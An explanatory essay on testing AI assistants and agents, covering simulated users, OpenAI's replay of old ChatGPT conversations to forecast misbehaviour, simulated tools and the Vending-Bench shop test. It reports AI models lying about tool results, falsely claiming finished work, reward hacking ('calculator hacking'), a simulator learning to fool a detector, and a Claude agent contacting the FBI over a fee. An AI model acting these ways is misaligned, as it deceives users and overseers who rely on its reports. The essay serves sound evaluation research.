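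Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can correct one habit while making others worse. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with less than 2% for people. Overall similarity to people, on an index from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work.

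### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers often contradicted τ-bench's automatic score. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had scored as successes.

Either verdict can be wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied even when the agent has refunded the wrong card. In other tasks the policy forbids what the customer wants, and the agent ought to refuse. When participants said policy had prevented success, the agent still passed the software's check 81% of the time. Both verdicts are reasonable in these cases, since the customer didn't get the refund but the agent followed the rules. Other researchers have also found faulty tasks and scoring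 errors in τ-bench, which probably explain some of the disagreement. A company would want both figures, since an agent can follow policy perfectly and still drive customers away.

A simulator's ratings of a conversation can also differ from people's. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete, but much more generous about the experience. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher on average. Training can bring simulators' ratings closer to people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes trained simulators whose ratings matched those from 909 human conversations better than prompted models' ratings did.

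### Errors in both directions

The success rates from Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulators make agents look too good. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators can also make agents look worse than they are. They first ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in these 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

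Their calibration error measures how far the simulated success rates are from the human ones. At each level of difficulty i, they take the difference between the two rates, ignore its sign, and weight it by w, that level's share of the human conversations:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. Two levels stood out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it managed only 39.0% with people. With equal weights, the error across these two levels is

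(|30.8 − 0| + |39.0 − 60|) / 2 = 25.9.

Such errors partly cancel out in an overall score. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with US participants was 45.2%. A developer who saw only these averages would think the simulator fairly accurate and would misjudge which tasks the agent could handle.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates how much the simulator understates success on the hardest ones. A simulated rate of 0% can't be too high, so any error there must be an understatement. With only five runs, an agent whose long-run success rate with the simulator on some task is 15% still has a 44% chance of failing every time. This is unlikely to account for the whole 31-point gap, but a fresh set of simulated runs would have made the comparison fairer.

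The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Two developers who used different simulators could mistake this nine-point difference for a difference between their agents.

Results also differed between groups of real customers. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because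 race and dialect went together in the sample, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from wording. Differences between countries, which they compared only among people aged 18 to 34, were not statistically significant.

A test with one simulated customer would have missed the gap between dialect groups. Seshadri and colleagues did find that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it represented worst. Prompting can therefore help in some cases, although the more ambitious prompt from Zhou and colleagues backfired.

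### People who were also playing a part

The human participants in both studies were also role-playing. They had a customer's name and goal but, like NIST's field testers, no stake in the outcome. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of the human mistakes may come from misreading the role-play instructions, which real customers don't have. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers show. The 63.6% success rate is therefore only a rough guide to how the agent would do with real customers.

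*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four language models, partly about subjects of their own choosing, and rank the models. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using a profile from a study two years earlier. In aggregate, the simulated participants' preferences among the four models correlated almost perfectly with the real participants' preferences (r = 0.98). Individual simulations were much less accurate. They chose the same favourite as the person they represented 40% of the time when they only judged conversations and 32% when they also wrote the user's side, compared with 25% for random guessing.

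The simulated participants were also more flattering and more alike than the real ones, and they avoided subjects that people raised, such as abortion and immigration. When they held the conversations themselves, they ranked whichever model came first as the best 44.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for people. GPT-4o is now an old model, but these results make it unlikely that the differences in the τ-bench studies arose only because people were acting. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The simulated users tended to leave out the misunderstandings and other friction that real users bring, which could make test results too optimistic.

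### Screening before a live test

A simulator that is wrong about individuals can still be useful for ranking systems. In a conversational search example from *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, but rankings of search systems based on the same model's relevance judgements were similar to those from human assessors. A company with thirty versions of an agent may need only a rough ranking to decide which few to try on customers.

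*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, uses a simulator to screen new versions of its credit-card support agent before a live test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. The simulator, Snowglobe, generates both the customers and the results of the agent's database searches, so the simulated tests don't touch real accounts. It can produce 100 conversations in under ten minutes. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

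To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues went back to four versions that Nubank had already deployed. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for five kinds of failure. The correlation between the real and simulated scores was 0.74. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle, so it put five of the six possible pairs in the right order. Kendall's rank correlation, which subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total, is

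(5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

This is encouraging but modest evidence, because a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. The simulator's design clearly mattered. When the researchers simply prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer, the correlation was −0.09 and the best version ranked last. Even Snowglobe's simulated customers were not very lifelike, writing a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers.

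Two changes that passed the screen then did well with real customers. A successor agent that handled a wider range of requests raised the share of sessions completed without a request for human help by 4.90 percentage points. It also raised customer satisfaction by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Nubank later replaced the agent's underlying model after screening 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The new model raised the share of self-service sessions by a further 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

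The live tests show that the changes worked, but not how much the screen contributed, because Alcobaça and colleagues give no live results for the versions that the screen rejected. Some of those might have done even better. They also report that development took 4.4 days per version with simulation and 21.2 days before simulation was introduced, but the two figures come from different agents in different periods.

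The screen may be most reliable for finding faults that don't require a lifelike customer. For example, it caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. It could not catch faults in the bank's own systems, because the simulator had replaced them. For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators first use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Evaluators should then report whether the ranking holds.

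### Simulators trained on real users

Developers train chatbots to be clear, helpful and polite, which prepares them poorly to imitate an impatient customer. Some researchers therefore train user simulators on messages from real users, often taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Early simulators of this kind sounded natural but tended to lose track of their goal or end the conversation too soon.

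Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with a simulator, UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They first trained a model to write the users' side of WildChat conversations. They then rewarded it for communicating its goal and for fooling a detector, a second model trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. In an experiment with a fixed detector, the simulator learned to fool it by keeping to a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns, without becoming more natural.

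Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it communicates at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying the instructions, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol prompted to play a user. Only 80.2% of real conversations met the standard, which shows that it is imperfect. UserLM-2.0 also came closer to the way people spread out information. Real users revealed 56% of their goal in the first message, whereas two prompted models revealed 70% to 77%.

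When goals had seven parts, only 12.6% of the simulator's conversations were valid, and a detector trained specifically on its messages could usually recognise them. Gul and colleagues trained the simulator on short chats without files or tools, so it may not suit a test like τ-bench. They also warn that simulators trained on real conversations could repeat users' private information.

There is some evidence that this kind of realism benefits real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no real improvement, while the copy trained with a simulator based on WildChat won 58%. The experiment used simulators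 for training rather than evaluation, but a simulator that is no use for training an assistant to work with people is probably also a poor way to test it.

Evaluators also need a way to tell a good simulator from a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing quality measures detected them. Three earlier sets of measures detected five or six of the faults, and the behavioural index from the 451-person study detected none. The comparison slightly disadvantages that index, because a set with several measures has more chances to detect a fault. One fault, cutting conversations short, improved some realism scores because the simulator's conversations normally ran too long.

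Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which caught all ten faults, and used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users. Evaluators may therefore need one simulator to choose between agents and another to predict how people will use the chosen agent.

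## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Simulated users tend to leave out the confusion and bluntness of real ones. A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can avoid this by reusing what its users wrote. It takes old conversations, deletes the chatbot's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. It grew out of *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 study by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. A pilot followed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test so far and compares forecasts with what the models did after release.

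### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Give each prefix to the new model, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product, and record its next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
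4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each. Here a grader is a language model with written instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone tells a meal planner about a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for "something Thai" on Thursday. The old model suggested a safe curry. In the replay, the new model receives the conversation through Thursday's request and suggests satay, which is usually served with peanut sauce. A grader flags the reply, and the user never sees it. The evaluators didn't have to invent this situation because it came from a user's conversation. Models also seem to identify replayed chats as tests about as rarely as they do real ones.

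Williams and colleagues use "5.4 → 5.2" to mean GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2. They calculate rates per reply rather than per conversation, so longer conversations count for more.

### The GPT-5 study

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. Software first removed identifying information from the conversations.

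The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material or replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing search results, claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done, and promising to keep working in the background when it can't. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for those nine it could also read the new model's chain of thought.

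The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers call these new forecasts "outcome-blinded". The team could not have fitted them to the results, but they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

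To measure how far a forecast was from the outcome, the researchers divided the larger rate by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / outcome, outcome / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. For harassment, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the outcome was 63.4, so the error was

63.4 / 36.5 = 1.7.

Some behaviours never appeared in a sample, and a rate of zero would make the error infinite. The researchers therefore estimated each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N the number of replies examined.

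OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would thus be 15 or 6.7. This measure does not reflect how common a behaviour is. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 replies and the outcome was 4.6, which is an error of a factor of 3.5 but a difference of only about three replies. For fabricated facts, the factor was smaller, at 2.5, but the forecast was too low by 195 replies per 100,000.

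### Which way the rates would move

Before a release, a developer wants to know at least which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

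Those percentages are 12 and 7 of the same 13 cases, pooled from three launches. The whole gap comes from five cases in which simulation was right and the prompts were wrong. Three of the five concern extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from either model and so predicted no change. This is a real weakness of difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes can't show which one is worse, but five cases are a small sample.

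Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times, and the difficult prompts did so 9 times. Some of these changes were too small to matter. The self-harm rate, for example, fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three launches, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

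The study's main test was therefore whether simulation could beat the assumption that nothing changes. It scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is again the number of flagged replies out of N. A lower loss is better. For GPT-5.4, simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three (a p-value of 0.66).

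Seven of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, outcome | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, outcome | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
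| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The best forecast, and one of the most useful, was for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing their results. This became three times as common, and simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

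A few categories determined the overall result. Simulation's loss, in units of 0.0001, was 9.74 lower than the other method's for lying about tools, but 9.96 higher for fabricated facts and 5.70 higher for calculator hacking. Its total loss over all 20 categories was 6.46 higher. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have had nearly equal total losses.

Simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. The first result slightly overstates simulation's advantage, because selecting large changes guarantees that the no-change forecast does badly. Still, developers most need warning of large changes.

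Simulation estimated the actual rates better than difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 content categories, but whether this advantage was statistically significant depends on the version of the analysis. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts from before the release and 0.006 with the April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. The researchers therefore say that this result should not count as confirmation. Simulation did not significantly beat the no-change forecast in any of the three versions.

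### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model opens its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

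Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. An automated audit of simulated replies from GPT-5.1 would have found it before that model's release. The researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, and their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. Because this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, it is unclear how often the audit would catch less common ones.

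### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, for example in how its tools respond. It can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. The team could separate the two after GPT-5.4's release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

- Environment error is the difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation.
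- Prefix error is the difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the simulation are the same, and only the conversations differ.
- Forecast error is the difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and GPT-5.4's real rate.

The first two ratios multiply to give the third, so they can partly cancel. Suppose the simulation reveals only half the instances of a misbehaviour, while the older conversations provoke it 1.5 times as often. The forecast will be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the real rate. That is an error of a factor of 1.3, smaller than the factors of 2 and 1.5 that produced it.

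For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software to generate replies than the live product did, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to imitate, because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a replay of 54,218 internal tasks.

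The simulated environment causes most of the problems, which is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people will ask. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart, and a bigger product change could shift the conversations much more.

Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but they now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

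### Forecasts for later models

Before a release, a developer can check the environment by rerunning the current model on its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

To forecast how the rates would change, OpenAI compared a simulation using GPT-5.6 Sol with one using GPT-5.5, instead of comparing a simulation with real use. A flaw that affects both simulations equally then cancels out. If both reveal only half of all cases, for instance, a behaviour that doubles will still appear to double. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of finished work would fall by about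 30%. The simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of categories it tested, so one or two of the predicted changes could easily be noise.

The fifth step proved hard to keep up. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4, but it acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 report that it later changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the outcomes. Improving a method can make its old forecasts harder to check. A developer could do both by keeping the old graders and running them once more on a sample of the released model's replies.

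### Older public chats as a substitute

Only a company with a widely used chatbot has recent conversations to replay. Outside evaluators could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replies also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

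A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If an outside evaluator forecasts a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anything from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they would not reveal a 40% rise.

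Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations ended about 18 months before the model came out. Old chats can therefore expose a new fault if an ordinary request is enough to trigger it.

The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents: lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work, promising background work and calculator hacking. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so they presumably use different measures. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a model can misreport the results of a long task only if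 a user has given it one. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

The outcomes in this test came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are far less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. WildChat might be an even worse guide to how coding agents behave.

### What outside evaluators still lack

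Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, a grader may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a statement that the model had reason to doubt. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour in WildChat replays rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar rise in their larger set of models, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. So an outside audit may work fairly well for some categories and poorly for those, like concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to see the model's reasoning.

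Unlike private conversations, public ones are available for anybody to replay with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented, high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

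Such close agreement is surprising, because one method uses everyday chats and the other uses scenarios designed to provoke deception or sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may reflect how a model acts when more is at stake. But they also consider that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An OpenAI model may also judge other OpenAI models leniently. The researchers repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also made by OpenAI, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

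The most serious gap is that outsiders can't carry out the fifth step. They can publish a forecast, but only the developer can see whether it came true. The evidence that WildChat works comes from OpenAI's private data, and nobody has shown that it works equally well for other companies' models. It might suit OpenAI's models best, since it consists of conversations with their predecessors. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check public sets of conversations against their own data and publish the results, as OpenAI did here. Developers would not have to release any private conversations, but outsiders would still have to trust their figures.

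### What old conversations can't show

A replay stops after one reply. If the new model responds to the request for something Thai by asking about allergies, the grader sees a sensible question but not the recipe that would have followed. To continue the conversation, evaluators usually need a simulated user to write the next message, which reintroduces the faults that replay was supposed to avoid. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

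The analysis of errors captures some of how people react to a new model. GPT-5.4's real conversations include users' responses to its earlier replies, and using them instead of GPT-5.2's conversations changed the forecasts by at most a factor of about 2.5. But these conversations date from the first few weeks after release, before people's habits had much time to change. Even an accurate forecast covers only the model's bad replies and doesn't measure how many people act on them.

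The excluded conversations may also differ from the rest. The study left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts, Codex, other companies' products that use OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Someone with an embarrassing medical question might well choose a Temporary Chat, and someone who wants a contract checked will probably attach it. The researchers compared their forecasts with outcomes from the same filtered traffic, so a good match is not evidence that the forecasts hold for the people and uses they left out.

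A good match doesn't show that the graders are accurate, either. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can be perfect even though both measured rates are half the true ones. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they warn that detecting deception often depends on a chain of thought that reveals the model's intentions, and a future model might reason less openly.

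The pilot in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 report tested the model without the product's other safeguards, so it estimated how often the model would write a bad reply, not how often a user would receive one.

Very rare failures are unlikely to turn up in a sample of this size, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would help detect rare failures, but not failures that depend on something the old model couldn't do. If a new meal planner can order groceries and the old one couldn't, none of the old conversations will contain a request to buy the ingredients, and replaying ten million of them would not show how often the new planner orders the wrong ingredients.

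## Agents and the surroundings they act in

A meal planner that can order groceries is an agent. Its actions depend on what is in the cupboard, what the shop has in stock, how much money is in the account and how the delivery driver answers a message. Its actions also change these things. If it buys peanut oil on Monday, the kitchen will contain peanut oil when the agent plans Thursday's dinner.

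A coding agent works in the same way on files, accounts and networks. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and it reads each response before choosing its next step. To replay an ordinary chat, evaluators need only the old messages. To replay an agent's work, they also need a response to every tool call, and Williams and colleagues note that one task can involve hundreds. Small faults in an imitation therefore add up. Suppose each imitated response matches the real one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 200 responses in a row all match is

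0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13.

The other 87% of runs would contain at least one response that the real system would not have given. Most of these faults might be harmless, but one missing file can change what the agent does for the rest of the task.

Evaluators could avoid such faults by connecting the agent to real systems, but then the agent could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. An unreleased agent might overwrite an employee's work or send confidential data outside the company.

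### A model that plays the part of the tools

To get around this dilemma, OpenAI uses a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the tools' responses. If the agent tries to delete a database, no data is lost, but the evaluators have a record of the attempt. Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 trajectories, or step-by-step records of tasks, from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They included only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sample may underrepresent work that depends on things other than code.

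Without help, the simulator has to guess what each file contains, so the researchers gave it four aids. The first was the record of the original task. When the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can repeat the old response, and when the command is only similar, it can adapt that response. The record also includes outages and dropped connections, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The second aid was a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run many commands on this copy and return the actual output instead of inventing it. The third was a searchable store of tool calls and responses from other tasks, which showed the simulator what a particular tool usually returns. The fourth was read-only access to network services, which let it look up what a request would probably have returned. This access doesn't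 help with actions that change something, such as emailing a colleague, so the simulator still has to make up the colleague's reply.

To test how realistic the result was, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, the beginning of a task and two continuations in random order. The real one came from GPT-5.4 working with real tools, and the other came from GPT-5.5 working with simulated tools. The judge labeled the simulated version as real in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, where guessing would give 50%. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to be cumulative.

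This result shows only that one model could not tell the versions apart, and a person might still be able to. The judge was the same model as the simulator, so it may overlook mistakes that it tends to make itself. An engineer who knows the code might notice that a set of tests finished in two seconds when it normally takes ten minutes. The researchers also revised the instructions for the simulator and the judge in alternation over eight rounds. This made the judge harder to fool, but it also fitted the simulator to that particular judge.

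A score near 50% can also hide errors that cancel out. If the judge always recognised simulated network responses but always mistook simulated file listings for real ones, it could score 50% while half the simulations had an obvious flaw. The two versions also came from different agents as well as different tools, so if the judge tended to take GPT-5.5's work for real because it was tidier, that would hide faults in the tools.

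More direct evidence comes from a test in which GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records. For a forecast, this similarity matters more than whether the simulation fools a judge, because a wrong file listing does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. But the original record is less useful when a new model takes a very different route through a task, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

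### A simulated vending machine

Some agents have to run for weeks and deal with people who have aims of their own. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety by giving agents businesses to run, has tested such agents both in simulation and in real shops. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real trial of the same kind of business at its San Francisco office in *Project Vend*.

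| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, writing emails with the help of data on real wholesalers | Andon Labs staff, acting as the wholesaler |
| Restocking | A second software agent | Andon Labs staff, for an hourly fee |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | About a month |
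| Runs | Five per model | One |

In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It has to find wholesalers, order goods, set prices and collect the takings. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, or 20% more, the formula gives roughly

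10 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.2) = 7 cans.

The program then adjusts this number for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods, and adds some random noise.

The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $907 for o3-mini and $844 for the one person who tried the task. Sonnet's lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived, then declared the business closed. It tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

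*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, the logs of Sonnet's most successful run show that it kept ordering new products instead of using what it already had in storage, so part of its high score came from unsold goods.

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one that covers a whole simulated year and scores models only on the money in their account. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by the research group Epoch AI, the new version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard has listed GPT-6 Astra first, with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn.

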